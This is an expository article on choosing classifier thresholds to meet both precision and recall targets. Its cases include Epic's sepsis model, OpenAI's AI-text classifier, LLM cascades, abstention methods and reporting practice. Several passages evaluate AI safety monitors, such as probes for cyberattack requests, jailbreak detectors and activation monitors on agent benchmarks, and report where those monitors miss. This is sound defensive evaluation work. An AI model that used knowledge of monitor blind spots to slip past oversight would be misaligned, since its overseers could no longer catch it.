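Part of the gap from Epic's figures comes from differences in how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had built a model of sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was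 recognized by clinicians".

Later work supported that criticism. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. A model that relies on tests and treatments a doctor has already ordered can have a respectable AUROC and still give the doctor no useful warning.

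Epic's own results also included precision, which CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) reported as 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. The higher figure is well above the precision Michigan found, but recall in the Michigan data was already down to a third at a threshold of 6. If the two scales are the same, recall there would have been no higher at 40.

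The model's ability to rank patients also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites belonged to one study, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A difference in sepsis prevalence alone would not have changed the AUROC.

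Precision and recall also depend on when an alert counts as correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, also at a threshold of 6. When they required sepsis to follow within six hours of the alert, recall was 14.7% and precision was 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the stay, the same alerts had a recall of 41.5% and a precision of 31.4%. These higher figures are a poor measure of early warning, because in half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

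### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, though more than 100 still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

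Two other evaluations recorded the new model's scores without showing them to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, using the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation.

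The table gives results at recalls close to 0.6. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the highest precision any lower threshold could have had, assuming it caught every case.

| Site | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Limit on precision at lower thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
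| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Mass General Brigham | Not stated | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Tufts Medicine | 25 | 0.62 | 0.145 | 0.21 |

Whether any threshold was good enough depends on how many missed cases and false alarms a hospital can tolerate. No threshold at any of the six sites caught two thirds of cases with two in five alerts correct. A recall of 0.6 with a precision of 0.2 was attainable in Oregon and at Emory, and just about attainable at MetroHealth and Mass General Brigham. Four false alarms for each correct alert may be acceptable if an alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient, but probably not if it leads straight to antibiotics.

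At Mass General Brigham, precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold, even at scores few patients reached. A threshold of 9 best balanced recall against false positives. It caught 82.4% of cases but flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and its precision was only 11.4%.

No single threshold would have given the same recall at every site. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases, while Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, even though each site had tuned the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections that begin outside hospital, which made up more of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth. They chose these thresholds on the same data they used to measure precision, but each site had more than 1,300 sepsis cases, so overfitting should be slight.

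A single threshold also performs very differently across age groups. At Tufts, the threshold of 25 caught 35% of sepsis cases among the youngest patients and flagged under 1% of those without sepsis. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but flagged 32% of those without sepsis. A lower threshold for younger patients might improve their recall. The model's ranking was weaker for the oldest group, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.87 for the youngest.

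Precision falls much further if every score counts separately. The usual method takes each patient's highest score, so many false alarms about one patient count as one. Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Precision averaged about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hourly figures are closer to what a clinician sees, although hospitals often silence repeat alerts. When the researchers simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have been correct.

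Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same scores, and changing the definition is a form of concept shift. The share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. The definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting gave the highest AUROC, 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the clinical definition the hospitals had used to train the model. Yet precision was lower at every threshold under the quality-reporting definition, because it counts fewer than half as many cases.

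The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' orders than the original did. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, AUROC did not fall much for scores from before the first antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactic acid test.

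### An alert that only needed a lower threshold

An alert can miss its target even when the target is attainable. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) tested a different model, built from five measurements such as temperature and heart rate, over 15 months in an emergency department. The target was a recall of at least 80% with no more than 15 false alarms a day.

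They had fixed the threshold at 0.05, which gave a recall of 76.4% and a median of about 10 false alarms a day. This missed the recall target but stayed below the false-alarm limit. A threshold of 0.036 would have raised recall to 80.1%, just above the target, with about 12 false alarms a day. This was an oracle threshold, chosen using the same data on which it was evaluated, but a slightly lower one would have left more margin on recall.

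Precision at 0.036 was 4.9%. The target was attainable because the researchers limited false alarms per day, which reflects how much work the staff can handle. The same alert would have fallen far short of a joint target with any ordinary minimum for precision.

### OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text

OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and set a high threshold to limit false accusations. In OpenAI's own test on English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of AI-written passages and 9% of human-written ones as likely AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

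Those rates would give a precision of 0.74 if half the passages were AI-written, and 0.24 if a tenth were. A lower threshold would have raised recall without reducing the 9% false positive rate. Even with perfect recall, precision could reach 0.9 only if at least 45% of passages were AI-written. A teacher whose students mostly write their own essays could not have reached 0.9 on both precision and recall at any threshold.

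Recent detectors are better, but the 2026 tests by Mady and colleagues and by Janga and Zhan show that paraphrased and short passages are still difficult.

### What operational records leave out

Operators often learn the true label only for the cases their system flags, whereas laboratory tests begin with labelled data. Suppose a misuse detector flags 1,000 prompts out of a million, and reviewers find that 600 are harmful. Precision is 0.6, but recall depends on the 999,000 prompts that nobody reviewed. If one in 10,000 of those is harmful, the detector has missed about 100 and its recall is 0.86. If one in 1,000 is harmful, it has missed about 1,000 and its recall is 0.38. To rule out the worse case with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged prompts and find none harmful.

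Hospitals have a milder version of the same problem. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had received a culture and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis were counted as not having it. If the model missed those patients too, its true recall was lower than reported.

Excluding patients from an evaluation can have a larger effect. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in the first hour if a patient's blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score, which removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, recall at Michigan's threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.42. The same calculation gives a recall of 0.48 to 0.54 at the other three sites.

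Alerts can also change the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop a complication without an alert system. The system flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, and prompt treatment prevents the complication in 20 of the 60. The hospital then records 80 complications, 40 of them among flagged patients. Because the records omit the 20 prevented complications, recall appears to be 0.50 instead of 0.60, and precision 0.20 instead of 0.30.

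Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. If the alert system changes the overall complication rate by c, then

true precision = observed precision − c / share of patients flagged.

In the example, c is −0.02 and the share flagged is 0.2, so the correction restores the precision of 0.30. The recall correction adds the prevented cases back to the total. Subtracting c from the observed complication rate of 0.08 gives 0.10. Missed cases make up 0.04 of all patients, so recall is 0.60.

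Estimating c is difficult. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment's effect and how many more patients receive the treatment, which requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Their evidence comes from simulations. The method allows only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) argues that a beneficial system's AUROC may fall after deployment because the remaining cases can be harder to predict. The paper suggests that this could apply to results like those from Michigan in 2021. However, this effect is unlikely to explain most of the original sepsis model's poor performance, given how badly the model did on data from before treatment.

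With sepsis, alerts can also bias the results in the model's favor. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help satisfy the definition of sepsis, so the alert can be counted as correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Running a model silently, as at Mass General Brigham and Tufts, avoids both kinds of bias from its own alerts.

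A silent trial covers only one mix of patients over one period. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in weekly performance, but they followed the model for less than six months. A hospital that opens a cancer ward or starts taking more transfers may need a new threshold, or may no longer have one that meets both its precision and recall targets.

Checking whether any threshold meets both targets requires the raw scores and the labels. The 2026 sepsis evaluations plot precision and recall at every threshold, so a hospital can look up its own target on a comparable site's curve. Outsiders have little more than the error rates at a chosen threshold for Gemini's probes, the 2021 sepsis validation and OpenAI's classifier.

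## Referral, abstention and other rules beyond one threshold

When no single threshold meets both targets, an operator can keep the classifier and change how scores turn into decisions, usually by using two thresholds. The system flags inputs that score at or above the upper threshold, clears those below the lower one, and refers the rest to a person or a stronger model.

### Two thresholds and a reviewer

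In the earlier covariate-shift example, 10% of inputs had a calibrated score of 0.95, 20% had 0.5 and 70% had 0.02, and no single threshold reached 0.9 on both precision and recall. Of 1,000 such inputs, 209 are positive: 95 of the 100 that score 0.95, 100 of the 200 that score 0.5, and 14 of the 700 that score 0.02. Suppose the operator flags the first group, clears the last, and sends the middle group to a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Together, the classifier and the reviewer flag 195 positives and 5 negatives, for a precision of 0.975 and a recall of 0.93. This requires reviewing 20% of all inputs.

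Both targets still hold with an imperfect reviewer who catches 94 of the 100 positives in the middle group and wrongly flags no more than 16 of the 100 negatives. But these inputs were the hardest for the classifier, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide. The operator also can't refer many fewer inputs. Even with a perfect reviewer, and with some of the middle group flagged or cleared at random, the operator would have to refer about 15% of inputs.

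If the reviewer makes no mistakes, recall depends only on the lower threshold, and the condition for meeting both targets becomes

false-positive rate at the upper threshold ≤ recall at the lower threshold × q/(1 − q) × (1 − P)/P,

where q is the prevalence and P the precision target. With one threshold, the same cut-off has to supply both rates. With two, the operator can lower one until recall is high enough and raise the other until the inequality holds, so any joint target becomes attainable if enough inputs go to review. The table applies this to three of the earlier examples with normally distributed scores, again with both targets at 0.9.

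| Shift | Best precision with one threshold | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Inputs referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence falls to 0.02 | 0.58 | 2.22 | 2.87 | 1.4% |
| The positives' mean falls to 2.5 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 1.96 | 11% |
| Some low-scoring negatives become positives | 0.38 | 0 | 1.83 | 38% |

Referral adds little work for the reviewer after the fall in prevalence, because the classifier still ranks inputs well and few of them score near the thresholds. It adds a lot in the last example, where the reviewer must also apply the new definition of a positive.

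### What referral costs in practice

Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling-window probe for cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified only the prompts that the probe scored between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone (2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash). Another setting also beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash about 2% of prompts if every prompt cost the same to classify.

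Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the larger model increased the error, presumably because the probe was more accurate on the prompts it scored confidently. The size of the gain from combining the two is uncertain, since the error bars are wide and the results come from a sweep of thresholds on the test data. The researchers measured weighted error, so the experiment does not show whether the combination would meet both a precision target and a recall target.

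More direct evidence comes from databases, some of which now let a user filter rows with a plain-language question that a language model answers for each row. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes the usual way to reduce the cost, in which a cheap model scores every row, an expensive one labels a small sample to set two thresholds, and only rows scoring between the thresholds go to the expensive model. Liskowski (2026), in *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, tested two such algorithms on six datasets, with 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models as the cheap and expensive models. One algorithm works from precision and recall targets. The other learns to calibrate the cheap model's scores and then trades errors against cost. The table shows the share of rows each algorithm had to refer to the expensive model to reach an F1 of 0.95, which guarantees that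 precision and recall are both at least 0.90.

| Dataset | F1 of the cheap model alone | Referred, target-based | Referred, calibration-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYT | 0.21 | 22% | 17% |
| SST-2 | 0.82 | 32% | 21% |
| BoolQ | 0.82 | 58% | 29% |
| MMLU | 0.82 | 63% | 44% |
| ArXiv | 0.53 | 62% | 62% |
| IMDB | 0.38 | 69% | 68% |

The cheap model's F1 is a weak predictor of how much referral is needed. F1 was lowest on NYT, but NYT needed the fewest referrals because under 1% of its rows are positive and the calibrated scores were enough to classify most rows confidently. On ArXiv and IMDB, reaching the target took more than 60% of the work of running the expensive model on every row.

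These figures count every referred row as correct because they treat the expensive model's answers as the truth. *CascadeFilter* (2026), which guarantees accuracy for a similar system, notes that its guarantee covers only agreement with the larger model. Extending it to correctness would require an upper limit on how often that model is wrong. The guarantee also does not cover another collection of documents without recalibration.

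Guarantees for such systems also differ in whether they cover the two targets jointly or separately. *ACTIS* looks for the pair of thresholds that requires the fewest calls to the expensive model while keeping the chance of missing at least one target below a set limit. Liskowski's formulation limits the chance of missing each target separately. With the 20% limit used in the experiments, this guarantees only a 60% chance of meeting both.

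Referral works poorly when a shift makes the classifier confidently wrong. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector gave few difficult harmless prompts a score between 0.1 and 0.9, so reviewing everything in that range would leave nearly all its false positives in place. The lower threshold would have to be close to zero for a reviewer to see the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed.

A shift can also overload the reviewers. In the calibrated example, no source data scored 0.5, so the same pair of thresholds would have referred nothing before the shift and 20% of inputs after it. The operator would at least notice this increase without labels.

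### When the two thresholds cross

Liskowski's target-based algorithm sets the lower threshold as high as it can while keeping recall on target, with a margin for sampling error. It sets the upper threshold as low as it can while a lower confidence limit on precision stays on target. When the upper threshold comes out below the lower one, the algorithm treats this as a conflict between the targets and replaces both thresholds with a single one, chosen to bring the ratio of recall to precision as close as possible to the ratio of the two targets. Liskowski describes this as relaxing both targets in the proportion the user specified. The algorithm then refers no more rows from that batch, but it estimates both thresholds again for the next.

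By the algorithm's own definitions, however, crossed thresholds mean that the targets are easy to meet. The upper threshold meets the precision target, and because it lies below the lower threshold, it has at least as much recall as the lower one, so it meets both targets on the sample. The harmful-message detector is an example if we ignore the margins for sampling error. With a precision target of 0.6 and a recall target of 0.7, the highest threshold with enough recall is 0.7 and the lowest with enough precision is 0.5, so they cross, and either one meets both targets. Using the upper threshold alone would be safer than searching for a balanced one, which may give up the margin for sampling error on one of the targets.

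Difficult targets push the thresholds apart and increase referrals. The main compromise comes when the referral budget runs out. For this case, Liskowski offers the option of classifying the remaining rows at the threshold with the highest F1, regardless of the user's targets.

Even a rule meant to split the shortfall between the two targets may leave all of it on one. In the calibrated example with no reviewer and both targets at 0.9, the balancing rule would choose a threshold of 0.5. Recall would meet its target at 0.93, but precision would be only 0.65.

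Relaxing the targets without telling the user is hard to defend. Liskowski argues for joint targets because false positives from a filter become spurious matches and biased counts in later steps of a query. A user who asked for a precision of 0.9 and unknowingly received 0.65 would carry the extra false positives into those steps. A best-effort answer can still be more useful than no answer, but the user needs to know that the guarantee no longer applies.

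### Decided cases and all cases

If nobody reviews the referred inputs, or the reviewer's decisions arrive too late to count, precision and recall depend on how the operator treats them. In the calibrated example, with the middle group referred, the possibilities are:

| Treatment of referred inputs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Decided correctly by a reviewer | 0.975 | 0.93 |
| Left out of the calculation | 0.95 | 0.87 |
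| Counted as cleared | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Counted as flagged | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Leaving the 100 positives in the middle group out of the denominator makes recall 95/109 instead of 95/209. A system could achieve perfect precision and recall over decided cases by deciding two obvious inputs and abstaining on the rest. Figures for decided cases therefore mean little without the share of each class that the system decided.

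Two recent methods for limiting both kinds of error differ on this point. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, calculate each class's error rate over all cases in that class, then minimise how often the classifier abstains. They describe abstention as the trade-off for controlling both errors at once. Counted this way, the classifier in the calibrated example misses 14 of 209 positives, or 6.7%, which is within a 10% limit.

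Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, divide errors by the number of decided cases only. The same classifier then misses 14 of 109 decided positives, or 12.8%, which exceeds the limit. They use this denominator because a rule can make few errors simply by rarely making a decision.

Rava and Gang's method starts with a trained classifier and separate labelled data. For every pair of thresholds, it counts the decisions and errors within each class and tests whether each error rate is below its limit. The tests account for the search over all pairs, so the method need not divide its error allowance among them. It then takes the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold among the pairs that pass, which leaves the fewest cases undecided. Both true error rates are within their limits with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

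The guarantee still holds under pure label shift, because each error rate is defined within a single class and the method never uses the prevalence. It does not extend to precision. Suppose both error rates are 10% and the system decides the same share of positives as of negatives. Precision over decided cases is then 0.69 at a prevalence of 0.2 but 0.16 at 0.02. To guarantee precision after such a shift, the operator would need a much stricter limit on false positives and would have to know the new prevalence and how often the system decides cases in each class.

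Stricter error limits can leave few people with a decision. Rava and Gang applied the method to records of 6,172 people from Florida to predict whether each would reoffend within two years. On average, the method left 35.5% of people undecided when both error rates were limited to 30%, 64.0% when the limit was 25%, and 95.8% when it was 20%. At the 20% limit, the method made no decisions in 570 of the 1,000 random splits of the data.

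Some of these undecided cases result from limited data. In a simulation with 500 labelled cases per class and limits of 10%, the method left 42.2% of cases undecided, while a rule based on the true distributions would have left 19.4%. More labelled cases would narrow that gap, but getting below 19.4% would require better inputs.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Abstention can also guard against inputs unlike anything in the training data. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, study a classifier that receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and may reject any of them. In their bounded precision-recall model, recall is the share of familiar inputs that the classifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar. The problem is to

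minimise the error rate on accepted familiar inputs, subject to recall ≥ R and precision ≥ P.

These targets concern what the classifier accepts, so meeting them does not ensure that its flags are correct.

The best rule uses the most accurate possible classifier for familiar inputs and accepts an input x when

r(x) + μ × g(x) < λ.

Here r(x) is the chance that the classifier is wrong about x if x is familiar (or, more generally, its expected loss). In the second term, g(x) is how much more likely x is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. The constants μ and λ depend on the targets and the data, and inputs exactly at the limit may have to be accepted or rejected at random. The rule uses both r and g because r alone would accept unfamiliar inputs that look easy, and g alone would accept familiar inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

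Rejecting every input satisfies the limits in the two previous methods, but here it gives a recall of zero, so the problem may have no solution. If a share u of inputs is unfamiliar, then under the earlier condition the classifier may accept at most R × (1 − u)/u × (1 − P)/P of them. With a precision target of 0.9, a recall target of 0.7 and a quarter of inputs unfamiliar, that limit is 23%. If half are unfamiliar, it is 7.8%. Because g separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs as well as possible, if no rule based on g alone can meet the targets, no other rule can.

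Franc and colleagues tried four methods with these targets on synthetic data where a quarter of the inputs were unfamiliar. The method that used r alone could not reach the targets, so they reported it as "unable" instead of giving an error rate. The method that used g alone had an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it accepted, and one that could combine the two signals freely had 12.9%. An operator would have to estimate u, which is difficult because nobody planned for the unfamiliar inputs. For their tests on real images, the researchers switched to limits that do not depend on u, because unfamiliar inputs were unrealistically common in the datasets.

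### Adding a second signal to the score

A second signal can also help a classifier that must decide every case. *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates to Improve Classifier Performance* (Arora, Merugu and colleagues, 2024) combined the score with an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which is high where the training data provide little evidence. Two inputs with the same score can have different chances of being positive if their uncertainty differs. On Criteo, a dataset of clicks on advertisements, 91% of a low-uncertainty group near the 98th percentile of scores were positive, compared with 87% of a high-uncertainty group above the 99th percentile. Any single threshold on the score that flags the first group also flags the second.

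Arora and colleagues divided inputs into bands by uncertainty and gave each band its own score threshold, choosing the thresholds together to maximise recall at a required precision. Like any rule that treats groups of inputs differently, this can create operating points that a single threshold does not offer. Finding the best combination of thresholds is computationally hard in general, but there is a fast exact method if every cell in the grid of scores and uncertainties holds the same number of inputs.

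| Dataset | Required precision | Recall, score alone | Recall, score and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.9 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Avazu | 0.7 | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| E-Com | 0.7 | 17.6% | 22.3% |

The relative gains are 22% to 42%, but recall remains too low to meet any ordinary joint target. Avazu and E-Com had no workable threshold for a precision of 0.9, so the researchers lowered the requirement. A second signal has to be very informative to make up for a large shortfall. In the calibrated example, it would have to sort the middle group as accurately as the reviewer, catching 94 of the 100 positives with at most 16 false alarms.

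The second signal can also be a known group, such as the hospital or the make of scanner an input came from. One of Arora and colleagues' algorithms recalibrates the scores within each uncertainty band, then applies a single threshold to the resulting probabilities. The same procedure would work for groups. Separate thresholds for each group can also meet a joint target that a common threshold misses, as in the earlier example of two groups with different score scales, without sending any inputs to a reviewer.

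Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough labels from every group. An operator with ten scanners would need the earlier minimum of 331 negatives and 36 positives for each scanner. With fewer labels, the thresholds may fit chance features of the sample. Arora and colleagues found that using too many bands had this effect, even with datasets of millions of inputs.

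## How to report that the targets were missed

When a classifier misses a precision or recall target on new data, the right response depends on whether another threshold would have met both targets. An operator's report should therefore give one of four verdicts, each of which needs different evidence.

| Verdict | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The carried-over threshold meets both targets | Lower confidence limits for precision and recall on labelled new data that both reach their targets |
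| The carried-over threshold misses, but another threshold meets both | An upper confidence limit below one of the targets at the carried-over threshold, and another threshold that passes the test in the first row on labels that played no part in choosing it |
| No threshold tested meets both | Confidence limits that rule out every threshold tested |
| Undetermined | Limits too wide to support any of the other three |

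The third verdict covers only the thresholds tested. Shire and Kim's sweep moved in steps, so it could have skipped a usable threshold. An operator can drop the word "tested" after ruling out every distinct score as a threshold, or after applying the earlier argument that uses the results at one threshold to rule out all of them. Even then, the verdict applies only to one classifier at one prevalence.

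An operator may also know that the carried-over threshold misses a target but not whether another threshold would meet both targets. The operator should then report the result as "missed, attainability undetermined".

### What to include

A reader needs the following items to check the verdict:

- The targets, and when the operator fixed them. Without a date, nobody can tell a target from a description of the result.
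- The source data and the new data, including how each sample was drawn. The verdict applies only to inputs like the new ones, and the differences suggest what kind of shift occurred.
- The prevalence in the test data and the prevalence expected in use. If they differ, so will precision.
- Who chose the threshold, by what rule and on which labels. This separates a carried-over threshold from an oracle threshold.
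- Precision and recall at the carried-over threshold, with counts and confidence intervals. The counts let a reader recalculate precision for another prevalence.
- The best precision at the required recall, and the best recall at the required precision. These show how large the shortfall is and what relaxing either target would gain. Both are oracle figures and need that label.
- Results by group. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that used only visible information had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% at its 5% threshold. Both false alarms came from tasks involving Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.
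- The unit on which an alarm counts. When Gao scored one attempt per case instead of ten, the same monitor's recall at the 10% threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.94, depending on which attempt counted.

### A completed report

A report on the earlier example, where scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for negatives and 3.5 for positives, can be short. Prevalence has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, and the developer has labelled 10,000 new inputs. The counts are invented but close to what those distributions would produce.

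| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The carried-over threshold misses the precision target. No threshold on this score meets both targets at the new prevalence. |
| Targets | Precision and recall of at least 0.9 each, fixed before the developer chose a threshold |
| Source data | 5,000 labelled inputs, 1,000 of them positive |
| New data | A random sample of 10,000 inputs from the first month of use, 200 of them positive |
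| Prevalence | 20% in the source data and 2.0% in the new data (95% interval 1.7% to 2.3%); expected to stay near 2% |
| Threshold | 2.22, the highest with a recall of at least 0.9 on the source data. The developer used no new labels to choose it. |
| Recall at 2.22 | 180 of 200, or 0.90 (0.85 to 0.94) |
| Precision at 2.22 | 180 of 309, or 0.58 (0.53 to 0.64) |
| Best precision with recall of at least 0.9 | 0.58, at a threshold of 2.22 (oracle) |
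| Best recall with precision of at least 0.9 | 0.71, at a threshold of 2.95 (oracle) |
| Evidence about other thresholds | The developer also picked 2.5 as a check before labelling. It caught 168 of 200 positives and flagged 61 negatives. True recall is therefore at most 0.89 at 2.5 and above, and true precision is at most 0.82 at any lower threshold. |
| Groups | Recall is 0.90 and precision 0.58 at both sites. The second site has only 80 positives, so its true recall could be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.96. |
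| Unit | One alarm per input, with every input from a different case |
| Next step | Test a second threshold, with a reviewer deciding inputs that score from 2.22 to 2.87 (about 1.4% of the total) |

The check at a threshold of 2.5 supports the second half of the verdict. The developer expected recall there to be about 0.84, far enough below the target for 200 positives to confirm that recall misses it. A check at the carried-over threshold could not support this half, because true recall there may be above 0.9, so a slightly higher threshold might still meet both targets.

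With only 1,000 labelled inputs, about 20 would be positive. The carried-over threshold would flag about 18 positives and 13 negatives, so true precision could be no higher than about 0.76, which is below the target. But at a threshold of 2.5, the detector would catch about 17 of the 20 positives and true recall could be as high as 0.97, so the verdict would be "missed, attainability undetermined". A developer with good reason to assume pure label shift could still conclude that no threshold meets both targets, because the prevalence of 2% is far below the break-even prevalence of 11.7%.

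### Cut-offs that studies leave out

Many studies report results only at the thresholds that worked best. Medical researchers call this selective cut-off reporting, and the best-known case is the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored out of 27. Clinicians usually treat a score of 10 or more as a positive screen, a cut-off that came from a study with only 41 cases of depression.

In *Selective Cutoff Reporting in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2017), Levis, Benedetti and colleagues measured the resulting bias. They obtained the raw data, covering 4,589 patients, from 13 of the 16 studies with published results in an earlier review. For each cut-off from 7 to 15, they pooled the results that the studies had published and compared them with the pooled results from all 13 datasets.

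Eleven studies had published results at the standard cut-off of 10, where the two estimates of sensitivity (recall) were similar. Only three to six studies had published results at any other cut-off, and there the estimates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. The estimate from published results was too low below 10 and too high above it. The two estimates of specificity were within one percentage point of each other at every cut-off.

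The bias arose because different studies published results for different cut-offs. Researchers tended to report lower cut-offs, which caught more cases, when the questionnaire missed many at 10, and higher cut-offs when it caught nearly all of them. The published average at a high cut-off therefore came mostly from samples in which the questionnaire had worked well. Over part of the range, pooled sensitivity even rose as the cut-off rose, which is impossible when every study contributes to every cut-off.

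A larger comparison, *Selective cutoff reporting in studies* (2021), found the same pattern in 30 PHQ-9 studies with 11,773 participants. Published results understated sensitivity by a median of 0.06 at cut-offs below the standard one and overstated it by a median of 0.07 at cut-offs above it. For a questionnaire on depression around childbirth, published results were accurate at cut-offs below 10 but overstated sensitivity at cut-offs above 13, by a median of 0.14.

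These studies concern sensitivity and specificity, but the mechanism isn't specific to depression or to those two measures. If developers publish precision and recall only at their best thresholds, anyone who pools the results will get a curve that doesn't match any classifier.

Fixing the cut-off in advance removes most of the bias. In the 2024 resampling experiment by Levis and colleagues, the best cut-off in samples of 100 people ranged from 2 to 21, and it matched the population's best cut-off of 8 in only 17% of samples. With the cut-off fixed at 8, average sensitivity was within one percentage point of the true value. Levis and colleagues recommend publishing results at every cut-off. For a classifier, that means a table of true and false positives at each distinct score, which readers can use to check their own targets.

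### Other ways to hide a miss

Reporting only AUROC would hide the failure in the completed example entirely, because it is 0.993 both before and after the fall in prevalence. AUROC can also favour the wrong monitor. In an exploratory test on the LASR refusal data, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 0.78 to 0.81 with fewer false alarms. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected it. (A version tuned for the 5% limit did worse than the original, so this is not a general recipe.)

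A single AUROC can also come from a lucky configuration. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the jailbreak detector MTK with 50 random seeds on each of four language models. The released version's seed had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth, and they draw no conclusion about why. On one model, recall for a single attack family ranged from 0 to 1 across seeds, although average AUROC was fairly stable. They recommend reporting results for several versions of the reference data, the false-positive rate on realistic traffic, and recall for each attack family at a stated limit.

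It is also misleading to present results at an oracle threshold as the detector's actual performance. "Recall of 0.71 at a precision of 0.9" is true of the labelled sample in the example, but the detector in use has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.58. If the operator moves the threshold to 2.95, they need to test the detector at that threshold on fresh labels.

Lowering a target after seeing the result is harder to detect. The same detector would pass with a precision target of 0.5. Operators sometimes have good reasons to relax a target, but they should report the original miss first and test the new target on unseen data. Gao fixed a minimum recall of 0.80 before calculating any error rates, and the best LASR monitor reached 0.78 at the 10% threshold. It would have passed with a minimum of 0.75 chosen afterwards.

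A detector that never raises an alarm, like the monitors on ST-WebAgentBench, automatically has a false-positive rate of zero, so the rate is not evidence that the detector is accurate. Gao calls this a "mechanical" zero and prints a dash in place of an error rate. Printing the number of alarms beside the rate would also keep readers from mistaking the zero for good performance.

### Three levels of claim

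Gao proposes a stricter system for deciding what a developer may claim about an activation monitor. It has three levels, and each requires the evidence for the one before:

1. Representation accessibility means that the model's internal states contain usable information about the target. The developer must fix the monitor during development and show that it ranks held-out cases well.
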